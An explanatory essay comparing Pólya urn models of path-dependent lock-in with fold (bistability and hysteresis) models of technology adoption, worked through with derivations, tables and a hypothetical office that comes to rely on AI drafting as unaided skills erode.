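# Pólya urn lock-in and fold bistability in technology adoption, and which of them delegation to AI resembles

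## Two accounts of how adoption gets stuck

Past choices can keep a technology dominant long after the conditions that led people to adopt it have changed, even if another would now serve as well or better. Economists call this lock-in. Two families of mathematical models explain how it happens. Urn models are named after the Pólya urn, an exercise in probability theory in which someone draws a coloured ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so that chance results early on change the odds of every later draw. In fold models, which don't require chance, an outside condition, such as a price, changes slowly until the stable state the population was in no longer exists, and the population then moves quickly to a different one.

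Both accounts are relevant to AI delegation, which means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise handle. Either mechanism could be the basis for the worry that people might become dependent on AI and be unable to go back, but the two call for different precautions.

### One office, told twice

In a hypothetical office, forty analysts write reports for clients. Three years ago they drafted everything themselves. Now an AI system writes nearly every first draft, and most of the analysts would struggle without it.

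In one account, the office came to rely on AI drafts through a series of accidents. In the first weeks nobody knew whether AI drafts were any good, so analysts wrote their reports the way colleagues had written the last few. By chance, an early AI draft pleased an important client, and the editor who disliked such drafts was on leave. Prompts and templates collected in a shared folder, so each analyst found AI drafting slightly easier than the one before. By the thousandth report, no single choice could change the office's habits much. If that early draft had displeased the client, the folder might now hold outlines for people to write from, and the analysts might still be drafting by hand.

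In the other version, chance plays no part. The AI system was expensive at first. Analysts tried it, but their own drafts were better value and colleagues copied whoever was doing well, so each burst of enthusiasm faded and the office went back to writing unaided. Then the price fell a little every quarter. As more reports went to the AI, the analysts got less practice and their unaided drafts got slightly worse, which weakened the office's tendency to return to unaided writing. At some price that tendency disappeared. From then on, a small rise in AI use reduced the analysts' skill enough to justify a further rise, and within months nearly everybody had switched. When the vendor later put the price back up, nobody returned to writing unaided, because by then their unaided drafts were poor.

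A visitor to the office today could not tell which version was true. The two versions differ on what would happen if the three years were repeated. In the first, the repeat could end quite differently, while in the second, any office with the same staff and prices would tip at about the same point. Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, treat these as two distinct ways for history to matter. In a deterministic system with several resting points, the starting position determines the outcome, and anyone who knew the rules could work it out in advance, whereas in a random process, shocks along the way also affect the outcome.

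### Positive feedback and the urn family

Both accounts require positive feedback, which means that a rise in an option's share makes the next person more likely to choose it. An option's share is the fraction of adopters who choose it, or the fraction of choices that go to it. A stock share counts all choices so far, while a flow share counts only those in the latest period, so an office can have a stock share of 50% for AI drafts and a flow share of 95% this month. Many technologies have negative feedback instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because the best dam sites are used first.

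Learning by doing is one source of positive feedback. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once actual designs had spent time in the air. Network effects are another source. Shy (2010) defines them as arising when a user's benefit depends directly on how many others use the same or a compatible technology. A shared folder of prompts in an office provides some of both kinds of feedback.

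Loss of unaided skill has the same effect, but it works by making the alternative worse while AI stays the same. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, describes it as a switching cost that grows the longer people have used AI. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) provide some experimental support in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help on request, and varied the cost of a request. Lowering the cost led to more requests, and the people who made requests did worse once the help was gone. Participants chose whether to ask, though, so part of that gap may reflect existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't. Short experiments of this type also do not establish lasting loss, a caution that *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*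 (2026) attaches to several of them.

The urn family grew out of the first two sources. W. Brian Arthur, an economist, recalled in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994) that most of the approach fell into place over a few weeks in late 1979, with help from physics, where systems with several possible end states were familiar. The 1983 paper models two new technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer who arrive in random order. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version, adapted from Arthur's later work. One type of buyer gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, the other type gets the reverse, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. While adoptions are roughly level, each type buys its favourite and the lead wanders like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead, even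 buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on and its lead keeps growing.

That end point is an absorbing state, a state the process cannot leave. Imitation can also produce one. If every analyst in the office only copies colleagues, and nobody drafts unaided any more, unaided drafting cannot return because there is nobody left to copy it from.

The economic historian Paul David gave the famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers had arranged the QWERTY keyboard partly to stop the typebars from jamming, but it outlived the machines that jammed. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, typists learned the keyboard that offices had,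 and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David compared the process to a generalised Pólya urn.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the example from 1990 on. According to Puffert, they argued that the rival Dvorak keyboard was at most a few per cent better, and that foresighted buyers and sellers usually find a way out of a truly bad standard. Their objection concerns whether lock-in does harm. Lock-in as defined above can occur between two equally good options, so the objection does not refute the models, even where it refutes claims of harm.

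### The fold family

A fold model can be pictured as a ball rolling downhill on a landscape, where the ball's position from left to right is the share of reports that the office drafts with AI. A valley floor is a stable equilibrium, because the ball returns to it after a small nudge. A hilltop is an unstable equilibrium, where the ball could in principle balance but any nudge sends it away for good. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the ball ends up in that valley, and the hilltop marks the border between two basins. The system is bistable if the landscape has two valleys at once, one with little AI drafting and one with a lot.

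The landscape itself can also change shape, slowly compared with the ball's movement. The driver of this change in the office is the price of AI. As the price falls, the valley on the left gets shallower and its floor moves towards the hilltop. At a certain price the floor and the hilltop meet and vanish, and the ball rolls into the valley on the right. That price is the fold (mathematicians also call it a saddle-node bifurcation). If the price then goes back up, the left-hand valley reappears, but the ball stays on the right until the price is high enough to remove the right-hand valley. This gap between the price of the jump forward and the price of the jump back is called hysteresis.

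The gap between the two thresholds can be wide. In a simplified version of the model from *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), an expert's unaided work is worth 1. The population jumps to heavy AI use when the basic benefit of AI-assisted work rises to about 0.925, but it jumps back only when that benefit falls to about 0.325. These numbers follow from chosen parameters and don't estimate anything real, but they show why undoing a price cut need not undo its effect.

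Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, traces this mathematics to Henri Poincaré's work on planetary orbits in the 1880s and credits Hassler Whitney with identifying the fold in 1955. The mathematicians René Thom and Christopher Zeeman brought it to a wide public in the 1970s as catastrophe theory. Zeeman (1976), in *Catastrophe Theory*, described a toy that anyone can build: a cardboard disk that pivots on a board, with two rubber bands attached near its rim. The far end of one band is fixed to the board, and the experimenter slowly moves the free end of the other. The disk mostly turns smoothly, but at one point it suddenly swings across. When the experimenter moves the band back, the disk passes that point smoothly and jumps at a different one.

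Zeeman also applied the theory to angry dogs, quarrels and stock markets. Critics attacked such applications from 1977 on, and economists dropped the theory almost entirely. Rosser thinks the economists overreacted. That seems right about the fold, since the mathematics was sound even though the theory had been applied loosely. Ecologists and climate scientists have used the fold a good deal since.

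### Whether to delegate, and to whom

So far the office has had one AI system and a choice about using it. Most offices also have to choose between rival systems, and the two choices are easy to confuse.

Arthur said explicitly that his 1983 model concerned two new technologies competing to replace an outmoded one. Buyers whose old equipment wore out had to take A or B. David's typists were likewise choosing a keyboard, and David took it for granted that offices would type. Frigerio and colleagues instead ask whether people adopt a technology at all. Their agents work with or without AI, and the model does not distinguish one AI system from another. Lambiotte's agents face the same choice.

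The sources of feedback divide in a similar way, though less cleanly. Network effects and a vendor's accumulated experience mostly favour one system over its rivals. Loss of drafting skill favours AI in general, since an analyst who can no longer write a report unaided may still be able to change systems in an afternoon. A rule that let offices take their prompts to another vendor would therefore make switching easier but do very little to reduce their dependence on AI in general.

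Adoption figures need the same care. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. That figure would be the same whether every firm used the same system or each used a different one.

Mathematically, urn and fold models can each describe either the choice of which AI system to use or the choice of whether to use AI. The first version of the office story was an urn-like account of whether to use AI at all, and a slow change in relative prices could push a market past a fold, from one vendor to another. The literature usually pairs urns with the first choice and folds with the second, but this is only a convention. Anyone who applies a result from one question to the other has to check that the feedback behind it also operates there.

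### The warning, and the claim about it

A fold is hard to manage because adoption may hardly change before it jumps. An office that drafts 10% of its reports with AI might be at only 12% a month before the jump. But the office recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears the fold. Suppose the vendor gives everyone a free month, and AI drafting rises to 20% and then drifts back. The speed of the drift is the recovery rate, and its inverse is the recovery time. Far from the fold, the extra use might fade in three weeks. Near the fold, it might take three months, even though the office's ordinary level of AI use is about the same.

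This is critical slowing down, the fall of the recovery rate towards zero as an equilibrium is about to lose its stability. The pull on the share is zero at both the stable and the unstable equilibrium, so the pull between them weakens as they move closer together. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, report that in models the slowing typically starts well before the fold, and that very small disturbances are enough to reveal it. Where nobody can test this by disturbing the share, its ordinary fluctuations should grow larger and last longer as the fold approaches. Such a warning would be valuable for reliance on AI, because hysteresis makes it much easier to act before the jump than after it. However, a large enough shock, such as half the analysts leaving at once, can push the share across the unstable equilibrium with no slowing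 beforehand.

A common claim is that slowing recovery separates the two families, because it gives warning of a fold but not of an urn's lock-in. There is a decent argument for this. The basic urn has no driver carrying it towards a threshold, and the choices that matter most come at the very beginning, before anyone has a record to examine. An urn's stock share does get sluggish, but only because each new choice is a smaller fraction of the total, and no jump need follow. After ten choices, one more can move the share by up to nine percentage points, and after a thousand by no more than a tenth of a point.

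But Scheffer and colleagues also note that slowing occurs before several kinds of threshold, including some with no jump, so it is not unique to folds. The claim is true of some urns and false of others, depending on the memory window and the response function, both of which the office story left vague. The memory window is the number of past choices that still influence the next one. For example, one analyst might look only at the last fifty reports, while another weighs every report since the beginning. The response function is the probability that the next chooser picks an option, given its current share.

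## Building an urn model and finding where it settles

The classic urn models have an unlimited memory window, so the first choice counts as much as the latest one. They differ in how the next chooser responds to the record, and that determines where the share ends up. The best-known economic example ends in monopoly, with one option taking the whole market, but Pólya's original urn does not. If each chooser asks three colleagues, the result can be an even split, a lasting division of about 85 to 15, or a monopoly, depending on how often people go along with the colleagues they ask.

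### Arthur's random walk

The decisive lead of twenty adoptions in Puffert's example comes out of a short calculation. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, set out the general version. Buyers of type R prefer technology A, buyers of type S prefer B, and the next to arrive is equally likely to be either. If nA and nB are the numbers who have already adopted each technology, the payoffs are:

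| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S buyer | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is greater than bR, and bS is greater than aS. The numbers r and s are the amounts each earlier adoption adds to the return for each type of buyer, and both are positive under increasing returns. Each buyer chooses the technology that offers the higher return at the time and keeps it, without waiting or trying to predict what later buyers will do. An outside observer knows all this and is missing only the order in which buyers arrive. Arthur was explicit that chance in the model means only that the observer doesn't know this order.

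An S buyer gives up on B when aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB. If d is A's lead, nA − nB, this condition becomes d > (bS − aS)/s. Likewise, an R buyer gives up on A when d < −(aR − bR)/r. These two values of d are the barriers. Once d passes either one, both types buy the leading technology, and d never returns to the range between them. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, derives the barriers this way and then treats the model as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state.

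Suppose each buyer's favourite technology starts out worth 10 and the other 8.1, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.2 to its value. The barriers are then at 1.9/0.2 = 9.5 in either direction, and since leads are whole numbers, the market locks in when d reaches plus or minus 10. An S buyer still does slightly better with B when A is nine ahead, but does slightly better with A when it is ten ahead.

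Between the barriers, the size of the lead doesn't affect the odds of which technology the next buyer chooses. If A is nine ahead, the next buyer is as likely to cut the lead to eight as to extend it to ten. The walk between the barriers is therefore a fair coin-tossing game, and we can answer most questions about the model with three results about such games.

Lock-in is certain because, in an endless queue, twenty buyers of the same type will eventually arrive in a row. That is enough to move the lead from any point between the barriers to one of them.

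A's chance of winning rises in a straight line with its lead. The chance from any d is the average of the chances from d − 1 and d + 1, since the next buyer moves the lead to one or the other with equal probability. Only a straight line has that property. It must be 0 at d = −10 and 1 at d = 10, so the chance is (d + 10)/20. From level that is one half, and from d = 5 it is 0.75. (The appendix's formula for equal arrivals has the technologies the wrong way round and gives B's chance as A's.)

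From a lead of d, lock-in takes an average of 100 − d² more buyers. This formula equals zero at both barriers and satisfies the rule that the expected wait from d is one buyer plus the average of the expected waits from d − 1 and d + 1. Lock-in therefore takes 100 buyers on average from a tie and 75 from a lead of five.

The market can therefore lock in while it still looks evenly divided. If A's lead reaches ten with the hundredth buyer, A has 55 adopters and B has 45. Every later buyer picks A, and by the thousandth buyer its share is 95.5%. The subsidy needed to reverse the outcome also grows quickly. Right after lock-in, a subsidy of a little over 0.1 on B would bring S buyers back to it. By the thousandth buyer, the subsidy would have to exceed 180, although B was worth 10 to them at the start. This is why Arthur thought that small taxes and subsidies no longer work once a market has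 locked in.

The winner need not be the technology that serves buyers best. If the S buyers' preference for B rises from 1.9 to 5.9 and nothing else changes, the upper barrier moves out to 30, and universal use of B is now worth more in total than universal use of A. A still wins one time in four from an even start, because it has 30 steps to go while B has 10. With the original barriers, increasing the share of R buyers from 50% to 55% raises A's chance from an even start to about 88%.

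Lock-in in this model depends on returns that keep increasing. If r and s are zero, there are no barriers. The lead fluctuates without limit, but it typically grows only like the square root of the number of buyers, so it shrinks as a fraction of the market and each technology's share approaches one half. If r and s are negative, both types of buyer turn to whichever technology is far enough behind, so the barriers reflect the walk instead of absorbing it, and the shares again approach one half. Arthur also pointed out that if the gains from experience level off, the market gradually comes to behave as it does under constant returns, and both technologies can survive. But the 1989 paper found that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse.

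Buyers in Arthur's model respond to A's lead in numbers, not to its share. A lead of ten is a 60% share after fifty buyers but only 50.5% after a thousand, so the share at which everybody chooses A falls towards one half as the market grows. The model therefore has no fixed response function, unlike a strict urn model, in which the next choice depends only on the share.

### The linear Pólya urn

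Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn, so the chance of adding a red ball equals the share of red balls, z, and the response function is f(z) = z. The office equivalent is an analyst who picks one earlier report at random and writes the new one in the same way.

After two draws the urn holds four balls. The probability of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the probability of three blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for two of each. Every possible composition remains equally likely after any number of draws. In the long run the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the general theorem, in which the final share follows a beta distribution that depends on the starting numbers.

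The urn settles, but neither colour has to dominate. One colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls in a fifth of all runs, and half of all runs end with both colours above 25%. The probability that either colour ends with the whole urn is zero. Starting with more balls of each colour makes lopsided results rarer. The standard deviation of the final share falls from 29 percentage points with one starting ball of each colour to 11 with ten of each.

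Sequences of draws of the same length with the same number of reds are equally likely. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. It follows from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's that the draws have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a biased coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand, with every bias equally likely. The coin tosses involve no feedback, so a single record of draws can't show whether early luck produced the final share or the share was set from the start.

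Pemantle says that economists tend to call this random limit "lock-in". The word fits because early draws have lasting effects. It fits only some runs in the narrower sense, where past choices keep one option dominant.

The result is also fragile. Suppose that each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. The share of red then goes to one half in every run, which Pemantle says strikes many people as counterintuitive. The extra ball gives the minority colour a tiny advantage, which is enough over an endless series of draws. But a formula for urns of this type in Franchini's *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) implies that halving the distance to one half takes about 10^150 times as many draws as there have been already, so for any practical purpose this urn behaves like Pólya's.

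### Urns with any response function

Now let the response function f(z) have any shape, with z as the share of option A. Let z(n) be the share after n choices, and let X be 1 if the next person picks A and 0 otherwise. A then has n·z(n) + X choices out of n + 1, which rearranges to

z(n+1) = z(n) + (X − z(n))/(n+1).

If analysts used AI for seven of the first ten reports, using it for the eleventh raises AI's share from 0.70 to about 0.73, and not using it lowers the share to about 0.64. The average value of X is f(z), so the expected change in the share is (f(z) − z)/(n+1). On a graph of f(z) against z, the share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal and fall where the curve is below it, so the share can settle only where the two meet.

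Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) proved in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* that, for any continuous response function, the share converges with probability 1 to some value z* at which f(z*) = z*. It settles even though every choice involves chance and the choices never stop, because the steps shrink. The step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so a steady push can take the share any distance, however late it begins. The total effect of chance depends on the squares of the steps, which add up to a finite number, so the random part of the movement dies out. The share therefore can't linger anywhere that f(z) stays clearly above or below the diagonal.

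When the curve meets the diagonal at several points, whether the share can settle at a given point z* depends on the slope of f there. Hill and colleagues showed that, provided f(z) never reaches 0 or 1, the share has a positive chance of ending at z* if f'(z*) is below 1 and no chance if it is above 1. When the slope is below 1, the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, so the average push is towards z* from both sides and z* is a stable equilibrium. When the slope is above 1, the average push is away from z* on both sides.

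A share that starts exactly at an unstable point gets no average push, but random choices still move it. In the proof that Pemantle sketches, the choices after the nth one can always move the share away from that point by an amount of order 1/√n. There is then a fixed minimum probability that the outward push carries it further away before chance can bring it back. Since this can happen again at every later stage, the share eventually leaves.

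The slope test fails when the slope is exactly 1. One such case is a touchpoint, where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it. If the curve lies above the diagonal on both sides, the share moves up towards the touchpoint from below and away from it above. Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, worked out when the share can settle there. It can if the curve's height above the diagonal, divided by the remaining distance to the touchpoint, tends to a value under one half as the share approaches from below. It can't if this ratio tends to a value over one half.

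The cutoff is one half because the random fluctuations shrink like n to the power of minus one half, while the share's remaining distance to the touchpoint shrinks roughly like n to the power of minus the ratio. If the ratio is below one half, the share approaches so slowly that the fluctuations are never large enough to carry it across. If the ratio is above one half, the share gets close while the fluctuations are still large enough to push it across, and then it moves away for good. A curve that touches the diagonal smoothly has a ratio of zero, so the share can settle at its touchpoint, but only by approaching from one side.

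At a touchpoint, a stable share and an unstable share meet, as the valley floor and the hilltop do at a fold. Mori and Hisakado (2018), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, use an S-shaped response function in which J is the strength of social influence and h is a built-in advantage for one option. With h = 0.5, the urn has a single stable share as long as J is below about 1.95. At that value a touchpoint appears away from the stable share, and as J rises further, the touchpoint splits into a second stable share and an unstable one. Without a built-in advantage, the even split becomes unstable as J rises past 1, and two stable shares gradually move apart from it.

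Even with positive feedback, every run can end at the same share, because a response function can rise throughout and still cross the diagonal only once. Franchini describes experiments in which the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt gave an answer or product an artificial lead, roughly 110 to 10 in one set of seven questions. Less appealing options could lose such a lead because participants followed popularity, but too weakly to maintain it.

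Alexandros Gelastopoulos and co-authors found a sufficient condition for an unappealing option to have a chance of lasting success. It covers cases where people are more likely to choose an option because it is ahead, however small its lead. Suppose 45% of people would choose A if the two options were equally popular. A can keep a majority if people's chance of choosing it is over ten percentage points higher when it is just ahead than when it is just behind.

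### Asking three colleagues

*Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1991) applies a majority rule to competing technologies. In an office version of the rule, an analyst looks at three earlier reports picked at random and checks whether most of them used AI. The analyst follows the majority with probability p and does the opposite with probability 1 − p.

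If z is the share of reports that used AI, all three samples used it with probability z³ and exactly two did with probability 3z²(1 − z). The chance of an AI majority is the sum of the two, 3z² − 2z³, and so the response function is

f(z) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3z² − 2z³).

The even split is always a resting point, because f(1/2) = 1/2 whatever p is. Its slope is 3(2p − 1)/2, which passes 1 at p = 5/6. Below that value the even split is the only place the curve meets the diagonal, and every run ends there. Above it the even split is unstable, and two new shares attract the process instead. Franchini gives them as

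z = ½ [1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1))].

At p = 0.9, the fraction under the root is 0.4/0.8, and the two shares are about 0.85 and 0.15. The slope at each is 6(1 − p) = 0.6, so both are stable.

| Chance p of following the majority | Slope at the even split | Stable shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.31 and 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.15 and 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
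| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 and 1 |

An uneven split can last only if analysts are quite conformist. If they follow the majority in their sample four times out of five, the effects of early accidents disappear and the split returns to even. At p = 0.9 those effects persist, but the losing method keeps about 15% of the reports indefinitely. When AI has 85% of the past reports, about 94% of samples show an AI majority. Some analysts go against their sample, which brings AI's share of new reports down to 85%, so its overall share stays the same.

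Dosi and colleagues wrote that the two lopsided shares exist for every p above one half, whenever people consult more than one earlier adopter. This is wrong for three consultations, where only the even split exists up to p = 5/6. The threshold falls as people consult more adopters, because a larger sample identifies the overall majority more reliably. It is about 0.77 with five, 0.73 with seven and 0.56 with 101. Their statement holds only in the limit of very large samples.

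At p = 0.9 this urn is bistable, and the even split separates its two basins of attraction. The share becomes less likely to cross from one basin to the other as more choices are made. If AI has six of the first ten reports, the office could still end up at either stable share, but if AI has 6,000 of the first 10,000, its share will almost certainly move to 0.85.

The move can also take a very long time. Franchini gives an equation for the average path of the share. For p = 0.9 and a share of 60% after 1,000 reports, it implies the share reaches 80% only after nearly five million reports. The convergence theorem gives the share's limit, but a real market or office may close or change its rules long before the share gets close to that limit. The same shrinking steps affect how an urn recovers from a disturbance, which matters for whether it can show critical slowing down.

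### When one option takes everything

The majority rule with p = 1 does produce monopoly. The simple slope test doesn't apply because f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, but the argument about unstable points still excludes the even split. As Pemantle notes, the share must go to 0 or 1.

Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski proved a more general condition in 1983, which Dosi and colleagues restate. Suppose nobody chooses A after some point, so its share z falls as people choose other options. At each step, f(z) is the probability that the next person would choose A. If these probabilities have a finite sum and none equals 1, A's share goes to zero with positive probability.

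In Pólya's urn, starting from one ball of each colour, the chance that the first N draws are all black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ..., which equals 1/(N + 1). This goes to zero as N grows, so red always returns. Under the three-colleague rule with p = 1, starting from one report of each kind, the corresponding product tends to 1/6, so one office in six would never write another unaided report after its first, and another one in six would never use AI again. The difference comes from how f behaves near zero. When A's share is 1%, a single random draw is A one time in a hundred, but the majority of three draws is A only about three times in ten thousand.

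With any p below 1, the chance of choosing A never falls below 1 − p, so the chances over successive adopters add up to infinity and neither technology can gain a monopoly. Dosi and colleagues concluded that imperfect information limits the tendency towards monopoly and lets both technologies survive, because it leads some buyers to choose the minority technology. Their result is stronger when each person consults only one earlier adopter. The market then ends up evenly divided for any p strictly between 0 and 1, while p = 1 gives Pólya's urn, in which any final share is possible.

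The strength of reinforcement has a similar threshold. Suppose the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the number of its past adopters raised to some power q. The slope at the even split is then q. For q below 1 the shares go to one half, for q = 1 the urn is Pólya's, and for q above 1 one option takes over. A theorem by Herman Rubin, which Pemantle sets out, shows that when q is above 1 the losing option gets only a finite number of further adopters, after which every choice goes to the winner.

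A share can also approach 100% without any such exclusion. If each red draw adds two red balls and each black draw adds one black ball, the number of reds grows roughly as the square of the number of blacks. When there are a thousand black balls, there are on the order of a million red ones. Red's share keeps rising towards 100%, but people never stop drawing black balls, though they draw them less and less often. In adoption terms, the minority technology's market share becomes negligible while its number of users keeps growing.

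## Building a fold model and calculating how recovery slows

A fold model tracks a flow share, such as the fraction of this week's reports that an office drafts with AI. How fast the share changes depends only on its current value and on the driver, so the model, unlike an urn, keeps no record of past choices.

### The cubic model

Let y be the share minus one half, so that y = −0.35 means a share of 15%. The simplest adoption model with a fold is

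dy/dt = −y³ + p·y + h,

where dy/dt is the speed at which the share changes. The term p·y is the positive feedback, and p is its strength. This term pushes the share up when it is above one half and down when it is below. The cubic term pushes back towards the even split, very weakly near the middle and strongly near the extremes. In an office, the reason might be that the last few reports to change over are the ones that suit the new method least. The driver h pushes in the same direction at every share, and a price cut for AI raises it.

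The share is at rest where dy/dt = 0, which means h = y³ − p·y. If p is positive, a graph of this h against y climbs to a peak, dips to a trough and climbs again. Its slope, 3y² − p, is zero at the peak, where y = −√(p/3), and at the trough, where y = +√(p/3). The height of the peak is

h = −(p/3)^(3/2) + p·(p/3)^(1/2) = 2(p/3)^(3/2),

because p·(p/3)^(1/2) equals 3(p/3)^(3/2). The trough lies equally far below zero. For any h between the two there are three resting points, and the middle one is unstable. At the peak, the low stable share meets the unstable one, and for any higher h only the high share is left. The folds are therefore at h = 2(p/3)^(3/2) and h = −2(p/3)^(3/2).

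If p is zero or negative, the graph rises throughout, so each h has one equilibrium and the share never jumps. Plotted with p on one axis and h on the other, the bistable region is a wedge that narrows to a point at p = 0. Mathematicians call that point a cusp and the whole picture the cusp catastrophe. Halving p cuts the range of h with two stable shares by about 65%.

### Raising the driver step by step

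Take p = 0.12 and count time in weeks. Then √(p/3) is 0.2 and the folds are at h = 0.016 and h = −0.016. (Nothing in the equation keeps the share between 0 and 1, but with this p the equilibria stay in that range as long as h is within about 0.065 of zero.)

To find the recovery rate, move the share a small distance x away from a stable equilibrium y. Substituting y + x into the equation and dropping the terms in x² and x³, which are tiny, leaves

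dx/dt = −(3y² − p)·x.

The disturbance decays exponentially at the rate k = 3y² − p. This rate is also the slope of the graph of h against y, so it reaches zero at the fold. With h = 0, the low equilibrium has y² = 0.12, so k = 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.24 per week.

| Driver h | Low stable share | Unstable share | Recovery rate per week | Recovery time in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4 |
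| 0.009 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 7 |
| 0.0144 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.068 | 15 |
| 0.01575 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 0.016 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | no finite value |

The low share only doubles on the way to the fold, while the recovery time grows tenfold by the fourth row. Economists who study networks call the unstable share a critical mass. At h = 0.009, if a free month lifts AI drafting to 40%, the share will fall back afterwards, but if it lifts it to 45%, the share will keep rising to 88%. At h = 0.01575, an increase of five percentage points is enough to tip the office into high use.

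At the fold, the low equilibrium is stable only against downward disturbances. If x is now the share minus 0.30, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.6x² − x³. Any upward disturbance grows until x reaches 0.6, a share of 0.90. Downward disturbances still fade, but no longer exponentially, and a drop of one percentage point would take over three years to halve.

"Jump" refers mainly to the change in which equilibria exist. The move itself can be slow, because the push near a share of 0.30 is still very weak just past the fold. If the price stops falling at h = 0.017, the share takes about 70 weeks to climb from 0.30 to 0.80, and at h = 0.020 it takes about 36. Once the share is near 0.90, the recovery time is short again, at under three weeks.

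If the vendor now raises the price, the share falls gradually from 0.90 to 0.85 at h = 0 and to 0.70 at h = −0.016, then drops abruptly to 0.10. The hysteresis in this example therefore spans 0.032 in h.

### Variance and correlation

Two formulas connect the share's ordinary fluctuations to the recovery rate k.

Suppose that random shocks keep arriving, and that a week's worth of them would on their own move the share by a typical amount s. Over a short time dt, recovery multiplies any existing deviation by 1 − k·dt, which lowers the variance V of the deviations by about 2k·V·dt. The new shocks add s²·dt. The variance settles where the loss equals the gain, so

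V = s²/(2k).

If the share is x above its equilibrium now, its expected deviation after an interval T is x·exp(−kT), because the deviation decays exponentially and later shocks are as likely to be up as down. The correlation between observations T apart, called autocorrelation, is therefore exp(−kT). The next table gives both indicators for shocks of s = 0.2 percentage points.

| Driver h | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation, one week apart | Correlation, four weeks apart |
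|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.0144 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.01575 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.016 | no finite value | no finite value | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Variance depends on the size of the shocks as well as on the recovery rate. If the shocks halved between h = 0.009 and h = 0.0144, the variance would fall from 0.13 to about 0.07 even though recovery had slowed by more than half. Smaller shocks wouldn't change the correlation, since s doesn't appear in its formula, but the interval between readings would. Weekly readings start out so strongly correlated that their correlation can rise only a little, and four-weekly readings show the change much more clearly.

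Both formulas assume that the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the unstable share. With shocks five times as large, the standard deviation in the fourth row would be 4.5 points, and the unstable share is only about four points away. Random shocks would probably push the share past the unstable share before h reached its value in that row.

### The square-root approach to zero

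The recovery rate doesn't fall in a straight line. Just below the fold, the equation for x is approximately dx/dt = 0.6x² − (0.016 − h). The stable equilibrium is at x = −√((0.016 − h)/0.6), and the recovery rate there is

k ≈ 2√(0.6·(0.016 − h)).

So the recovery rate k shrinks with the square root of the distance left to the fold. Cutting that distance to a quarter only halves the rate, and most of the slowing comes late. As the driver h rises from 0, k falls to half its starting value at 71% of the way to the fold and to a tenth at about 99%.

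An observer who fits a straight line to the rates will therefore expect the fold too late. The first two rows of the table, 0.24 at h = 0 and 0.15 at h = 0.009, give an estimate of h = 0.024, which is 1.5 times the true value. Squaring the rates first works much better, because k² falls in nearly a straight line close to the fold. The same two rows then give h = 0.0148, which is slightly early. In practice, errors in the measured rates would also affect both estimates, and these errors can be large.

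D'Souza, Epureanu and Pascual (2015), in *Forecasting Bifurcations from Large Perturbation Recoveries in Feedback Ecosystems*, proposed a method that can use large disturbances to locate a fold before the system becomes bistable. In the cubic, suppose AI is so expensive that h is −0.024 and the only equilibrium is one of low use. A free trial pushes the share up to 0.90. When the trial ends, the share falls back, slowing to 0.8 percentage points a week around 0.70, where the high-use state will later appear. At h = −0.020, the speed at the same place is 0.4 points a week. A line through these two speeds reaches zero at h = −0.016, which corresponds to the price at which high use can first sustain itself.

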